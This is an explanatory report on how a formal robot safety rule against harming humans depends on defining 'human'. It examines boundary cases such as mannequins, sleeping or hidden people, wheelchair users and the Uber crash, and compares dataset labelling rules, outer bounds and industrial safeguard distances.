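# What counts as a human being in a robot's formal safety rule: the boundary cases

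## The rule that a robot must never harm a human, and the word it depends on

A formal safety rule states in mathematical logic something that a machine will never do. If engineers can describe both the rule and the machine exactly, they can try to prove that the machine will follow the rule. Most people would want a robot to follow the rule Isaac Asimov's stories made famous, that it never harms a human being. Both "harm" and "human" are hard to define formally. "Harm" has its own technical literature, and this report takes it as already defined. The report covers how a definition of "human" should treat an unborn child, a man in a bear costume, a mannequin, a driver inside a car, a patient under anaesthetic or a corpse.

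### What a proof of safety consists of

Verification, in the plain account that Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give, is the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Testing is one way to do it. Formal verification does it by logical proof, and it needs three things:

- a specification, which is the exact statement of what the system must do or never do;
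- a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings;
- a proof that everything the model allows also satisfies the specification.

For example, the specification for a lift might be that the doors never open between floors. The model lists the possible states of the motor, doors and cabin, and the ways one state can follow another. The proof shows that no sequence of steps, however long, leads to a state with the doors open and the cabin between floors. A tester could try ten thousand sequences and still miss one that does.

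A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. So nobody has to trust the person or the AI that found the proof. But a checker can only confirm that the proof establishes the specification, not that the specification is the one anybody wanted.

### The protective rule and a robot arm

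In logical notation the rule about robots and humans looks like this:

∀x (Human(x) → ¬Harms(robot, x))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The formula therefore means that for every object x, if x is human, then the robot does not harm x. A rule of this form is a protective rule. Human(x) is the human predicate, the formal condition that returns true or false for "x is a human being".

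An if-then statement written with this arrow is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So if Human(x) is false, the statement is true no matter what the robot does to x.

Suppose a robot arm in a workshop clamps crates with a force of 400 newtons, and "harm" means pressing on something with more than 100 newtons. Ana is standing at the bench, Ben is asleep on the floor, and a 60-kilogram crate is beside him, all within the arm's reach. The engineer programs the arm to evaluate the human predicate before each movement and never to press with more than 100 newtons on anything for which the predicate returns true. She might define the predicate in one of three ways.

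| Definition of Human(x) | Ana | Ben | Crate | Is the rule provable? | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is upright and moves by itself | true | false | false | yes | crush Ben |
| x weighs more than 40 kg | true | true | true | yes | harm nobody, but never clamp the crate |
| false for every x | false | false | false | yes | crush Ana and Ben |

With the top definition, the proof checks each object in turn. For Ana the predicate returns true, so the program keeps the force under 100 newtons and the rule holds. For the crate and Ben it returns false, so the rule holds automatically for both, even while the arm presses on Ben with 400 newtons. Every step of the proof is valid, and the sensors are not at fault, since the model correctly records Ben as lying still. The fault is entirely in the definition, because humans are not always standing upright and moving.

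Ben is a missed human, meaning a human whom the predicate or the sensors classify as something else. Under the 40-kilogram definition, the crate is a false alarm, meaning a non-human object that they classify as human. A missed human can be killed. Because of this false alarm, the arm can no longer clamp the crate, which is its job. In the bottom row, nothing counts as human, so every machine satisfies the protective rule, and the arm would satisfy it without any programming.

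A slightly wrong definition of "human" could do more than slight damage, even though Ben rarely sleeps on the workshop floor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for a complicated concept such as harm. A proxy may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against the proxy. A proxy for "human" has the same weakness. If the arm's planning software searches for the fastest route, and going round Ana takes extra time while going through Ben takes none, the search will favour routes through Ben.

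### Where the question arises

The meaning of "human" matters in practice because Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, propose to prove that real machines obey such rules. They argue that proof is the only dependable way to control AI systems more capable than people, and they hold that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". In what they call a "provable contract", secure hardware inside a device, such as a drone or robot, checks that an action complies with a formal specification before the device takes it. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given the same year, Tegmark (2023) stated the goal in its strongest form, as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

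Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for somewhat less. Their plan combines a safety specification, a world model and a "verifier", which may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation where a proof is out of reach. One of their examples is a household robot that cleans rooms and brings things to people, with a specification that includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans. To explain what a specification is, they use nearly the same rule as above, that the system never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. They say this rule becomes well defined given formal definitions of harm and causation, but they do not mention that it also needs a formal definition of "human".

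The obvious objection to the programme is that a proof about a model of a robot cannot rule out physical faults such as worn gears, a dirty lens or a defective transistor. Leahy and colleagues write that it may be impossible to formally verify many complex systems themselves, so engineers verify models of them instead. An autonomous machine also maintains an internal picture of its surroundings, and it is unclear how anyone could verify that this picture is accurate.

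Advocates of provable safety reply that engineers can design machines from the start so that their safety can be proved, instead of having to verify whatever machine happens to exist. They would use parts whose behaviour they understand and stay within the range where that understanding holds. Bridges are an encouraging precedent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

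That reply is reasonable for beams but less so for a kitchen with children in it. Even if the world model were perfect down to the last atom, somebody would still have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as safe, because physics does not contain that information. For the protective rule, somebody would have to specify which arrangements count as a human being.

An error in the world model and an error in the definition of a human affect the guarantee differently. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system with a proof behind it satisfies its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, that gives about 90 per cent. We can therefore estimate how much an imperfect model weakens the guarantee. The figure does not reflect a bad definition, because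 the arm that crushes Ben satisfies its specification with probability 1. Since adequate specifications are hard to formulate, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several at once, or a probability distribution over them. This might help if the candidate definitions fail in different cases, but people still have to write the candidates, or at least judge them.

Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans do that job, with AI assistance. They would start with easier requirements, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, before anyone formalises harder ones such as "don't drive humanity extinct". "Never harm a human" depends on the same undefined noun as the extinction requirement, though it looks much simpler.

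By 2026 the proposals had moved in that easier direction. The largest test of them is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. Its director, Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 how its aims had changed. The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. International agreement on that now looks less likely to come in time, and the programme has shifted towards tools for AI-assisted verification, initially for cybersecurity.

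Proofs have become much easier to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team working with AI agents proved that the Signal messaging app's compiled encryption library does what its specification requires. The agents produced 5.3 million lines of proof about the individual machine instructions and another 1.2 million about the cryptography, but most of the team's effort went into the specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," the researchers concluded. This was the case even in cryptography, a branch of mathematics where the terms have exact definitions before anyone starts. Ammann expects a similar shift in other fields as proof scales up, with trust concentrating in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. For a household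 robot, the human predicate would be a high priority in that audit.

### Three questions that people run together

A complaint that "the robot can't tell what's human" could be about meaning (what "human" applies to), fact (whether, given that meaning, a particular object is a human), or detection (whether the robot's sensors and software can find out).

It helps to see where each enters the proof. Write Detected(x) for "the robot's sensors and software classify x as human". A robot can act only on what it detects, so engineers will normally reach the protective rule through two premises:

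- Sensing: ∀x (Human(x) → Detected(x)). The robot detects every human.
- Control: ∀x (Detected(x) → ¬Harms(robot, x)). The robot harms nothing that it detects as human.

Leahy and colleagues divide the requirement that a vehicle stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian into how the system perceives the pedestrian, what it decides and how it carries out the decision. They warn that verifying each level is easier than joining them up. Because they start with perception, they take for granted that everyone knows what a pedestrian is.

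Everyone would agree that a roofer asleep under a tarpaulin on a building site is human, but the robot's camera detects only a blue sheet. The proof of the protective rule assumes that the sensors detect any human present, so it fails here even though the control software is flawless. Changing the definition of "human" would not protect the roofer, but a thermal camera or a policy of treating every covered shape as occupied would.

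An embryo in a laboratory dish presents the opposite problem. The label gives its age to the hour, and a microscope shows every cell. Detection could hardly be better, and people who agree on all of those facts still disagree about whether a human being is in the dish. A better microscope won't help. Until somebody settles the meaning, Human(embryo) has no agreed value, and so neither does the sensing premise. (Whether the meaning has a sharp edge to find is a further problem, and it belongs to the philosophy of vagueness.)

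The question of fact is easy to overlook beside the questions of meaning and detection. Suppose a theme park has two identical bear costumes, one with an actor inside and the other with a motor. Everyone agrees on what "human" means, and under that meaning the predicate is true of the actor and false of the motor, whether or not any camera can tell the costumes apart. Whether the predicate is true depends on what is inside the costume, and detection is the attempt to find that out.

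Some specifications erase the distinction between being human and being detected as human. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, none at all, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want. At level 4 the top layer is logic, and trained neural networks link human concepts to physical states, which is attractive for a word as hard to define as "human". But if the network is the robot's own image classifier, Human(x) and Detected(x) become the same condition, and the sensing premise is true by definition. The specification then treats the undetected roofer under the tarpaulin as not human, and the proof still goes through. A network that worked from a full description of the physical state, rather than from camera images, would avoid this problem. Whether it classified the embryo as human would still depend on how somebody had labelled the training examples.

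### The boundary cases

Something is a boundary case if people, laws or definitions disagree about whether it is a human being, or if a plausible definition misclassifies it. The cases that matter for the protective rule fall into three groups, which cause errors for different reasons.

Some humans are hidden by mascot costumes, protective suits or cars. They are clearly human, so the main risk is that the robot misses them, usually because detection fails. The definition can also exclude them if it requires visible skin or a human outline. The rule applies to "every x", so if the world model lists a car as a single object, the driver may not be among the things the rule covers.

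Other objects only look human, such as mannequins, statues, and photographs on the side of a bus. A definition based on appearance can lead a robot to mistake them for people. But tightening the definition to exclude a very realistic mannequin could also exclude a person who is standing still, since the two look much the same.

The remaining cases concern the unborn, the unconscious and the dead. The dispute over the unborn is about what "human being" means, and laws and moral traditions differ on it. Hardly anyone denies that an unconscious patient is human, but a definition that relies on speech, movement or present awareness will miss her, just as the workshop definition missed Ben. A dead body still has human shape and ancestry, and stays near normal body temperature for an hour or two, so a definition that relies on those features will still count it as a human being.

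## Writing a first definition of "human"

The workshop engineer now needs a better definition than "upright and moves by itself". She could write it in words, as a list of body parts, or as a physical property that a sensor can measure. She could also have people follow written rules to mark the humans in a large set of photographs. Engineers have tried all of these, mostly for cars, so much of the evidence is about "pedestrian", which is narrower than "human" but is difficult to define in the same ways.

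### Dictionaries and formal vocabularies

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) looked up "pedestrian" in Merriam-Webster, which defines it as "a person going on foot". That definition excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes wheelchair users, but the entry for "person" leads to "human", which is no easier for a machine to apply. They conclude that one can keep replacing each term with a supposedly more basic one "without ever reaching a fixed point".

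Their two attempts fail for different reasons. "A person going on foot" is reasonably clear, so a proof could use it, but it is wrong because it would leave a wheelchair user as unprotected as the workshop definition left Ben. "Person" has the right meaning, but it gives no test for deciding whether an object is a person, so nobody can start a proof with it. They add that any definition outside mathematics has some of this ambiguity. The ambiguity is a bigger problem in machine learning, because the specification contains a word like "human" while the machine receives an array of pixels.

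Computer scientists have also published machine-readable entries for "person". Schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to label their pages for search engines, describes a Person as "alive, dead, undead, or fictional". FOAF ("Friend of a Friend") is a vocabulary for describing people and their connections on the web. Its entry defines something as a Person if it is a person, and the editors add that they don't nitpick about whether people are alive, dead, real or imaginary. SUMO is an ontology, a catalogue of concepts with logical statements that relate them. Its entry for Human describes modern man, the only remaining species of the genus *Homo*, and does not mention the dead or the fictional.

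The web vocabularies' broad definitions suit their purpose. A library catalogue should be able to list both Jane Austen and Sherlock Holmes, and classing both as persons harms nobody. Including Holmes in a protective rule would also be harmless, because a robot cannot harm him and so the rule always holds for him. But if the rule also covered the dead, a robot that moves bodies in a mortuary would have to treat them exactly as it treats the attendant.

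A more basic problem is that these entries hardly help anyone decide whether a given object is a person. The logical part of FOAF's entry states, for example, that every Person is an Agent and that no Person is an Organization, which rules out the Red Cross. To find out whether it also rules out the crate in the workshop, the engineer has to look up "Agent", which FOAF defines as things that do stuff, a description that might also fit the robot arm.

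SUMO has more content, and the content is risky. It places Human under a broader concept, CognitiveAgent, which it describes as having responsibilities and the ability to reason, deliberate and make plans. Suppose the engineer formalised that description as it stands:

∀x (Human(x) → CanReason(x))

It follows that anything unable to reason is not human. A newborn can't make plans, and neither can a patient under anaesthetic. A proof checker uses only the formula, so it can derive that the patient is not human, whereas a sympathetic reader would take the description to be about what humans are typically like.

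### Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, do not expect anyone to define "pedestrian" completely, so they ask how much of a definition engineers can write down. They use two kinds of condition. A sufficient condition is one that only members of the class meet, so meeting it rules an object in. A necessary condition is one that every member meets, so failing it rules an object out. With "human" in place of their "pedestrian", their examples become:

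- Sufficient: ∀x (FullBody(x) → Human(x)), where FullBody(x) means that x has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing.
- Necessary: ∀x (Human(x) → Under8Feet(x)).

A condition that is both necessary and sufficient is a complete definition, because it either includes or excludes every object. Salay and Czarnecki claim much less for their two conditions, saying that each holds only "with high likelihood". Here is how the two conditions apply to six objects.

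| Object | Full body, standing? | Under 8 feet? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, standing at the bench | yes | yes | human |
| A woman in a wheelchair | no | yes | nothing |
| A fire hydrant | no | yes | nothing |
| A 20-foot lamp post | no | no | not human |
| A standing shop mannequin | yes | yes | human (wrong) |
| Robert Wadlow, standing | yes | no | human and not human |

The woman in the wheelchair is sitting, so she does not meet the sufficient condition, but she could still be human without meeting it. She is under 8 feet tall, so she meets the necessary condition, but so does the fire hydrant. The written conditions therefore leave both cases undecided. Salay and Czarnecki are aware of this and use a wheelchair user as their own example. In one of the designs they describe, ordinary program code applies the written conditions first and passes undecided cases to a trained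 model. That is sensible engineering, but it leaves nearly everyone who is hard to classify to the trained model, because the written definition settles only easy cases such as lamp posts and people with all their limbs in view.

Wadlow, an American who died in 1940, is the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11.1 inches. The sufficient condition classifies him as human because he had two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, but the necessary condition classifies him as not human because he was over 8 feet tall.

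For a proof, this is worse than a single wrong answer. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the engineer's model includes Wadlow, she can prove that the arm never harms anyone, whatever the arm does. If the model includes nobody like him, the proof works normally, but the two conditions together imply that no complete standing body reaches 8 feet. The guarantee then depends on a false statement about human height that nobody meant to make. "With high likelihood" is a reasonable qualification for image software, which people judge by its error rate, but it is lost once the condition begins with "for every x".

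The definition would include Wadlow if the engineer raised the limit to ten feet. Excluding the mannequin is harder because it has every part on the list. The engineer would have to add a property that living bodies have and plastic ones lack, and a list of parts contains no such property.

Salay and Czarnecki also write the sufficient condition out in full, for an image I:

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I : Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

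The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there exist", so the formula requires two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head somewhere in the image. Unlike the English version, it omits the standing posture, and its "Connected" clause covers the legs, torso and arms but not the head. A headless dummy with a spare head on the shelf behind it would satisfy the formula. This was only an illustration in a long technical report, and the slip is easy to repair. But two specialists made it in a one-line definition, and a proof built on that definition would have used the formula rather than the sentence they had in mind.

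Even a corrected formula has what they call a grounding problem. The formula defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which are no easier to specify. It is unclear, for example, whether "leg" includes a prosthetic leg or the leg of a pair of trousers on a washing line. To check whether an array of pixels satisfies the formula, the machine needs a definition of each part, and a definition of "leg" will mention knees and feet. Writing the words in logical notation doesn't stop this regress, which Delseny and colleagues also met in the dictionary.

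They suggest getting round the problem by defining a human with a jointed wire-frame figure instead of logical symbols. Software can try to fit the figure to an image directly, and people can look at it and understand roughly what it will match, which they can't do with the inside of a neural network. But the methods that fit such figures well still learn part of the model from examples. The wire frame also has a human outline, so it would fit the mannequin and miss someone under a blanket.

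Another of their tools, the invariant, may be more useful for the protective rule than the list of parts. An invariant is a change to the input that must leave the output the same. If a classifier finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find one when the whole scene moves one pixel to the right, or when snow is falling. The engineer could similarly require that the value of her predicate Human(x) must not change when x sits down, falls asleep, puts on a coat or loses an arm.

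These requirements would have immediately ruled out the workshop definition, under which Ben stopped counting as human when he lay down. They also don't require any definition of "leg". But they only require the predicate to give the same answer before and after the change, so a predicate that is false for every object satisfies all of them.

### A saw that stops for sausages

A measured quantity avoids the grounding problem because an instrument can measure it directly. The best-known safety device of this kind is a table saw made by the American company SawStop. The saw puts a small electrical signal on its blade. Skin conducts electricity, so when a finger touches the blade, the body draws off part of the signal. The electronics detect the drop and drive an aluminium block into the teeth, which stops the blade in about five thousandths of a second, so the user normally suffers only a nick.

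In effect, the saw has a predicate, Human(x), that is true of anything that touches the blade and draws off more than a set amount of signal. The predicate depends only on physical quantities, so an engineer could state the rule "the blade stops whenever Human(x) is true" exactly and test it as rigorously as she liked.

The predicate is also not a definition of "human", because it is true of other things. SawStop's salespeople demonstrate the saw by pushing a hot dog into the blade, which triggers the brake. Aluminium triggers it too, and very wet wood can. Each false alarm costs the owner a brake cartridge and usually a blade, so the saw has a bypass mode that turns the brake off for cutting conductive material. The predicate is then false for everything, including fingers.

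The predicate can miss people in other ways. A thick glove delays the signal until the blade has cut through to the skin. A prosthetic hand made of dry plastic would not trigger the saw at all, though its owner might consider it part of herself. Since the predicate applies only on contact, the saw cannot distinguish a person standing a foot away from an empty room. Waiting for contact is acceptable for a saw that stops before the cut gets deep, but a robot arm that presses with 400 newtons might already have injured someone by the time it measured anything.

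Conductivity works well as a test for a table saw because almost everything that touches the blade is either dry wood or a person, and the two conduct very differently. In a kitchen, the same test would also count the sink, the cat and a bowl of soup as human. So a crude physical property may be enough when the designer controls what the machine can come into contact with. The programme that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would need a predicate that still works when the surroundings change.

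### Rules for people who label images

The perception software in most automated cars learns what counts as a pedestrian from examples, usually images in which people have drawn a box round each pedestrian. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, explain why this fits badly with ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars. The standard assumes that engineers specify everything a system does. Hoss et al. report a view from the literature that engineers can fully specify perception only by defining a training set.

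Researchers disagree about whether a training set can serve as a definition. Delseny and colleagues would count the data as part of the specification and hold it to the same requirements, such as correctness and completeness. Salay and Czarnecki don't accept it as a substitute, because a specification can cover infinitely many possible objects, while a training set covers only the objects in its photographs. They also calculate that without a specification, only about half of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods still apply, even if engineers can understand how the software works. Their objection seems right for proofs, which need a statement about every x.

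Publishers of large datasets give their annotators written rules for deciding what goes in a bounding box. Because these rules have to cover thousands of real street scenes, they address boundary cases that dictionary definitions leave out.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes one of the best-known driving datasets. Two papers on image labelling, *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) and *CorrMem* (2026), reprint its rules for pedestrians, including "Mannequins, statues, billboards, posters, or reflections of people are not labeled". By contrast, the company Motional instructs annotators of its dataset, which *nuScenes* (2020) describes, to treat a mannequin as an adult pedestrian.

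Other publishers avoid a yes-or-no answer. In CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for street scenes, annotators mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as "ignore regions", where whatever the software finds does not affect its score. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) has a separate class for depictions and reflections of people. In Open Images, Google's large collection of labelled photographs, a person on a poster still gets a label, and a flag marks it as a depiction.

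The rulebooks disagree just as much about people who are certainly human. The table sets out some of the differences.

| Object | Dataset | What annotators do |
|---|---|---|
| Mannequin | Waymo | leave it unlabelled |
| | nuScenes | label it as an adult pedestrian |
| | CityPersons | mark an ignore region |
| Person on a poster | Waymo | leave it unlabelled |
| | CityPersons | mark an ignore region |
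| | *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* | use a separate class |
| | Open Images | label it and flag it as a depiction |
| Child in a stroller | Waymo | draw a box round the child, without the stroller |
| | nuScenes | include the child in the stroller's box |
| | *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* | label a rider, with a separate box for the buggy |

Annotators for nuScenes sort their boxes into 23 classes. For the contest in which researchers' detection software competes, the organisers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 examples, which left ten. *nuScenes* shows that adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian", while strollers and wheelchairs became "void", along with animals and debris. Because a person in a wheelchair shares the wheelchair's box, the contest leaves out wheelchair users, even though it counts a mannequin as a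 pedestrian. Wheelchair users were left out because they were too rare in the streets of Boston and Singapore to make a useful class, not because anyone decided they weren't human.

Many disagreements between rulebooks wouldn't matter for the protective rule. Waymo's annotators label a person on a bicycle as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian, which helps predict where she will go. The engineer can define Human(x) as "x is a pedestrian or a cyclist" to protect both. *InfraParis* (2023), a set of labelled street scenes from the Paris region, puts wheelchair users in the same class as people riding bicycles and horses. This grouping is harmless if the rule counts everybody in the class as human.

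Combining classes doesn't help with a person who has no label of her own. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) has a class called "Pedestrian with Object", which includes, for example, someone pushing a stroller. The class's age setting is either adult or child, so one label can't describe both a father and the baby he is pushing, and the dataset has no separate class for strollers. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset about mobility aids, treats a wheelchair and the people with it as a single unit, but it also has labels for the seated person and the person pushing. A rule that begins "for every x" needs those separate labels, or it may count two people as one object.

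Drivers are an extreme case because their label depends on whether the car has a roof. Under the labelling policy of Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset that CityPersons builds on, annotators label the driver of a car without a roof as a separate human. If the car has a roof, the driver is visible only through the glass, and annotators include him in the car.

The boxes can also make an otherwise sound condition fail. Under Waymo's rules, a single label covers a pedestrian and any item under two metres that she is carrying. A protester holding a placard above her head could therefore be part of a labelled object more than 8 feet tall, and Salay and Czarnecki's necessary condition would rule her out if applied to that object. Both rules are reasonable by themselves, but Waymo's label treats x as the person plus her placard, while the condition is meant for the person alone.

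Some rules define a human as whatever the annotator can recognise. Waymo's annotators leave an object unlabelled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuScenes team discarded every box that contained no radar or lidar (laser distance measurement) points, since the object was probably hidden or far away. This is reasonable for training a detector, because software can't learn from a person who left no trace in the data. As a definition, though, it merges Human(x) with Detected(x), so the roofer under the tarpaulin doesn't count as human. Waymo's *Perception* explains that Waymo also leaves whole areas of some scenes unlabelled, such as the far side of a highway, so a definition based on its labels would wrongly exclude the people there too.

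EuroCity's annotators handle doubt more carefully. They mark an ignore region if something is under 20 pixels or if they aren't sure it belongs to the class. InfraParis had its annotators choose "unlabeled" when uncertain and write down any new type of object. An engineer could borrow both ideas. Giving the predicate a third value, "undecided", at least records which cases the definition doesn't settle, and a log of new cases shows where to extend the definition. But a protective rule must still resolve the undecided cases, because the arm will either press or not.

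*Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) argues that no finite set of rules will cover every imaginable case. It considers the border between "pedestrian" and "rider", where a person with at least one foot on the ground counts as a pedestrian. This rule works well for telling someone pushing a bicycle from someone riding it. But it also turns a cyclist into a pedestrian when she puts a foot down at a red light, and it gives no answer if a parked car hides her legs. A default for hidden legs would settle that case, but the next one would need another rule. The paper also argues that a longer guide causes errors because annotators have to remember it. It bases these claims on experience of labelling and doesn't offer a proof.

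### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

Adding conditions about the surroundings can improve a weak definition. Salay and Czarnecki suggest, for example, that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road and can't be in a shop window, because a figure there may be a mannequin. Such conditions are easy to check and nearly always true. The window condition would remove most false alarms from mannequins, but it would also exclude a person dressing the window.

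On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. During those seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

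The investigators traced this to the design of the software, which made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Being at a crosswalk had in effect become a necessary condition for being classified as a pedestrian on the roadway, and Herzberg was not at one. The misclassification also affected the software's prediction of her path, because it predicted an object's path partly from its type and assumed that a bicycle or a car would keep to its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that something was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

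The labelling rules would clearly have covered her. She had her feet on the ground, so she passes the test in *Ambiguous Annotations*. Waymo's rules count someone pushing a bike as a pedestrian and leave the bike out of the bounding box. Neither rule depends on where in the road the person is.

The crash had other causes too. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture. A correct label alone might not have saved Herzberg, since the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and was designed to hold back hard braking for one second after that.

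## Deciding which way the definition should err

Every definition the engineer has tried so far misclassifies somebody or something. But she may not need an exact one. For the protective rule, she can use a precise condition that is deliberately too broad, as long as its only mistakes are false alarms.

### A proof that never evaluates "human"

An outer bound is a precise condition broad enough to include every clear and every disputed human. If O(x) means that x meets the outer bound, the engineer needs two premises:

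- Coverage: ∀x (Human(x) → O(x)). Every human meets the outer bound.
- Safety: ∀x (O(x) → ¬Harms(robot, x)). The robot harms nothing that meets the outer bound.

Ben is human, so by the coverage premise he meets the outer bound. By the safety premise the robot harms nothing that meets it, so the robot does not harm Ben. The same reasoning works for any other human, which gives the protective rule:

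∀x (Human(x) → ¬Harms(robot, x))

The robot evaluates only O(x), which can be about size, weight or anything else an instrument can measure. The coverage premise still contains the word "human", and people have to judge whether that premise is true. But this is much easier than agreeing on a definition. If O(x) is "x is a physical object", two people who disagree about whether an embryo is a human being can both accept the proof, because they agree that an embryo is a physical object. A useful outer bound would have to be narrower, and some theories of vagueness cast doubt on whether anyone can draw one.

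Small children weigh less than 40 kilograms, so the workshop's 40-kilogram definition is not an outer bound. If a small child wandered in, the coverage premise would be false and the proof would not guarantee her safety. The definition looked like an outer bound because it covered both Ana and Ben, and its only error was counting the crate as human.

An inner bound is a precise condition narrow enough to include only undisputed humans, such as "a standing adult with a living, visible face". It would be the wrong choice here, because a robot that spares only what meets the inner bound may crush everyone else. (An outer bound is a necessary condition and an inner bound is a sufficient one, but both have to hold without exception.)

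### Obstacles instead of pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki recommend a similar substitution for cars. They propose that before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers check whether they can specify it completely, and write an ordinary program if they can. A requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres fails this check because the full set of conditions for being a pedestrian is unclear, but one to detect obstacles within 10 metres passes because lidar, radar and signal processing can do the job.

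The obstacle requirement is also the stronger of the two, since a car that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian. It is therefore sufficient if the purpose is to avoid hitting pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki give the exception of a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and so needs to know which is the pedestrian.

They also point out that some software both draws boxes around objects and classifies what is in them. If only the boxes matter for safety, developers don't need to hold the classification to the same standard. Collision avoidance would then not depend on whether a child in a stroller counts as a pedestrian.

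A requirement about obstacles covers people whom the term "pedestrian" deliberately excludes. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. A pedestrian rule therefore leaves out drivers and cyclists, but the obstacle requirement covers them because cars and bicycles are obstacles. It would also have applied to Elaine Herzberg however Uber's software classified her, although the car would still have had to predict where she was going.

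Someone still has to define "obstacle". A plastic bag can reflect a laser, and a person lying in the road rises only a little above the surface. If the developers set a minimum height to exclude the bag, they may exclude the person too. They can measure height, so they can test the requirement, but each exclusion could make the coverage premise false.

In *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer discuss proving safety properties of ground robots in terms of moving obstacles. A robot can't be guaranteed never to collide, because something else can always run into it. They therefore used a weaker condition called passive safety, under which the robot avoids collisions by stopping, and if there is a collision anyway, whichever party was still moving is to blame. They acknowledge that a robot can satisfy this condition by stopping right in front of a train.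 It could presumably also do so by stopping in front of a running child.

The other drawback is that the robot may not finish its work. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, an obstacle that can move however it likes could always block the robot's path. A proof that the robot will reach its goal therefore has to assume that its surroundings are reasonably cooperative. A broader outer bound makes the robot stop for more things, so that assumption becomes harder to satisfy.

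### Machines that stop for anything

Factories have long used safeguards that work this way. A light curtain is a set of light beams across the opening of a machine, and the machine stops if anything interrupts a beam. A laser scanner mounted near the floor does the same for an area. These devices normally don't distinguish a person from a trolley or a falling box.

The international standard ISO 13855 covers how far from the machine to put them. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines a detection zone as one in which the device detects a "specified test piece". So the outer bound is, roughly, "x is in the zone and is at least as easy to detect as the test piece". Facts about humans enter through the separation distance, which is the shortest distance between the detection zone and the danger that gives the machine time to stop before anyone reaches it:

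S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a safety equipment manufacturer, explains the terms. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time the whole system takes to respond and stop the machine. D_DS is how far a part of the body can get past the device before the device reacts. Z allows for other factors that depend on the installation, such as measurement error.

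*3D detection zone* (2026), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), gives an example in which a camera system above a robot monitors the space around it. People walk at 1,600 mm per second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, so K × T is 480 mm. Z is 50 mm for uncertainty about where the person is, plus the size of the smallest object that the system reliably detects.

| Smallest object detected | K × T | Reach past the device | Z | Separation distance |
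|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 50 + 55 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 + 70 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 + 200 mm | 1,580 mm |

A system that can detect objects as small as 55 mm will typically detect an arm once the elbow enters the zone, so only the forearm and hand can get through undetected. A system that can only detect objects of 70 mm or more can't reliably detect an arm at all, so the calculation has to allow for a whole outstretched arm. The 15 mm difference therefore adds almost half a metre to the distance.

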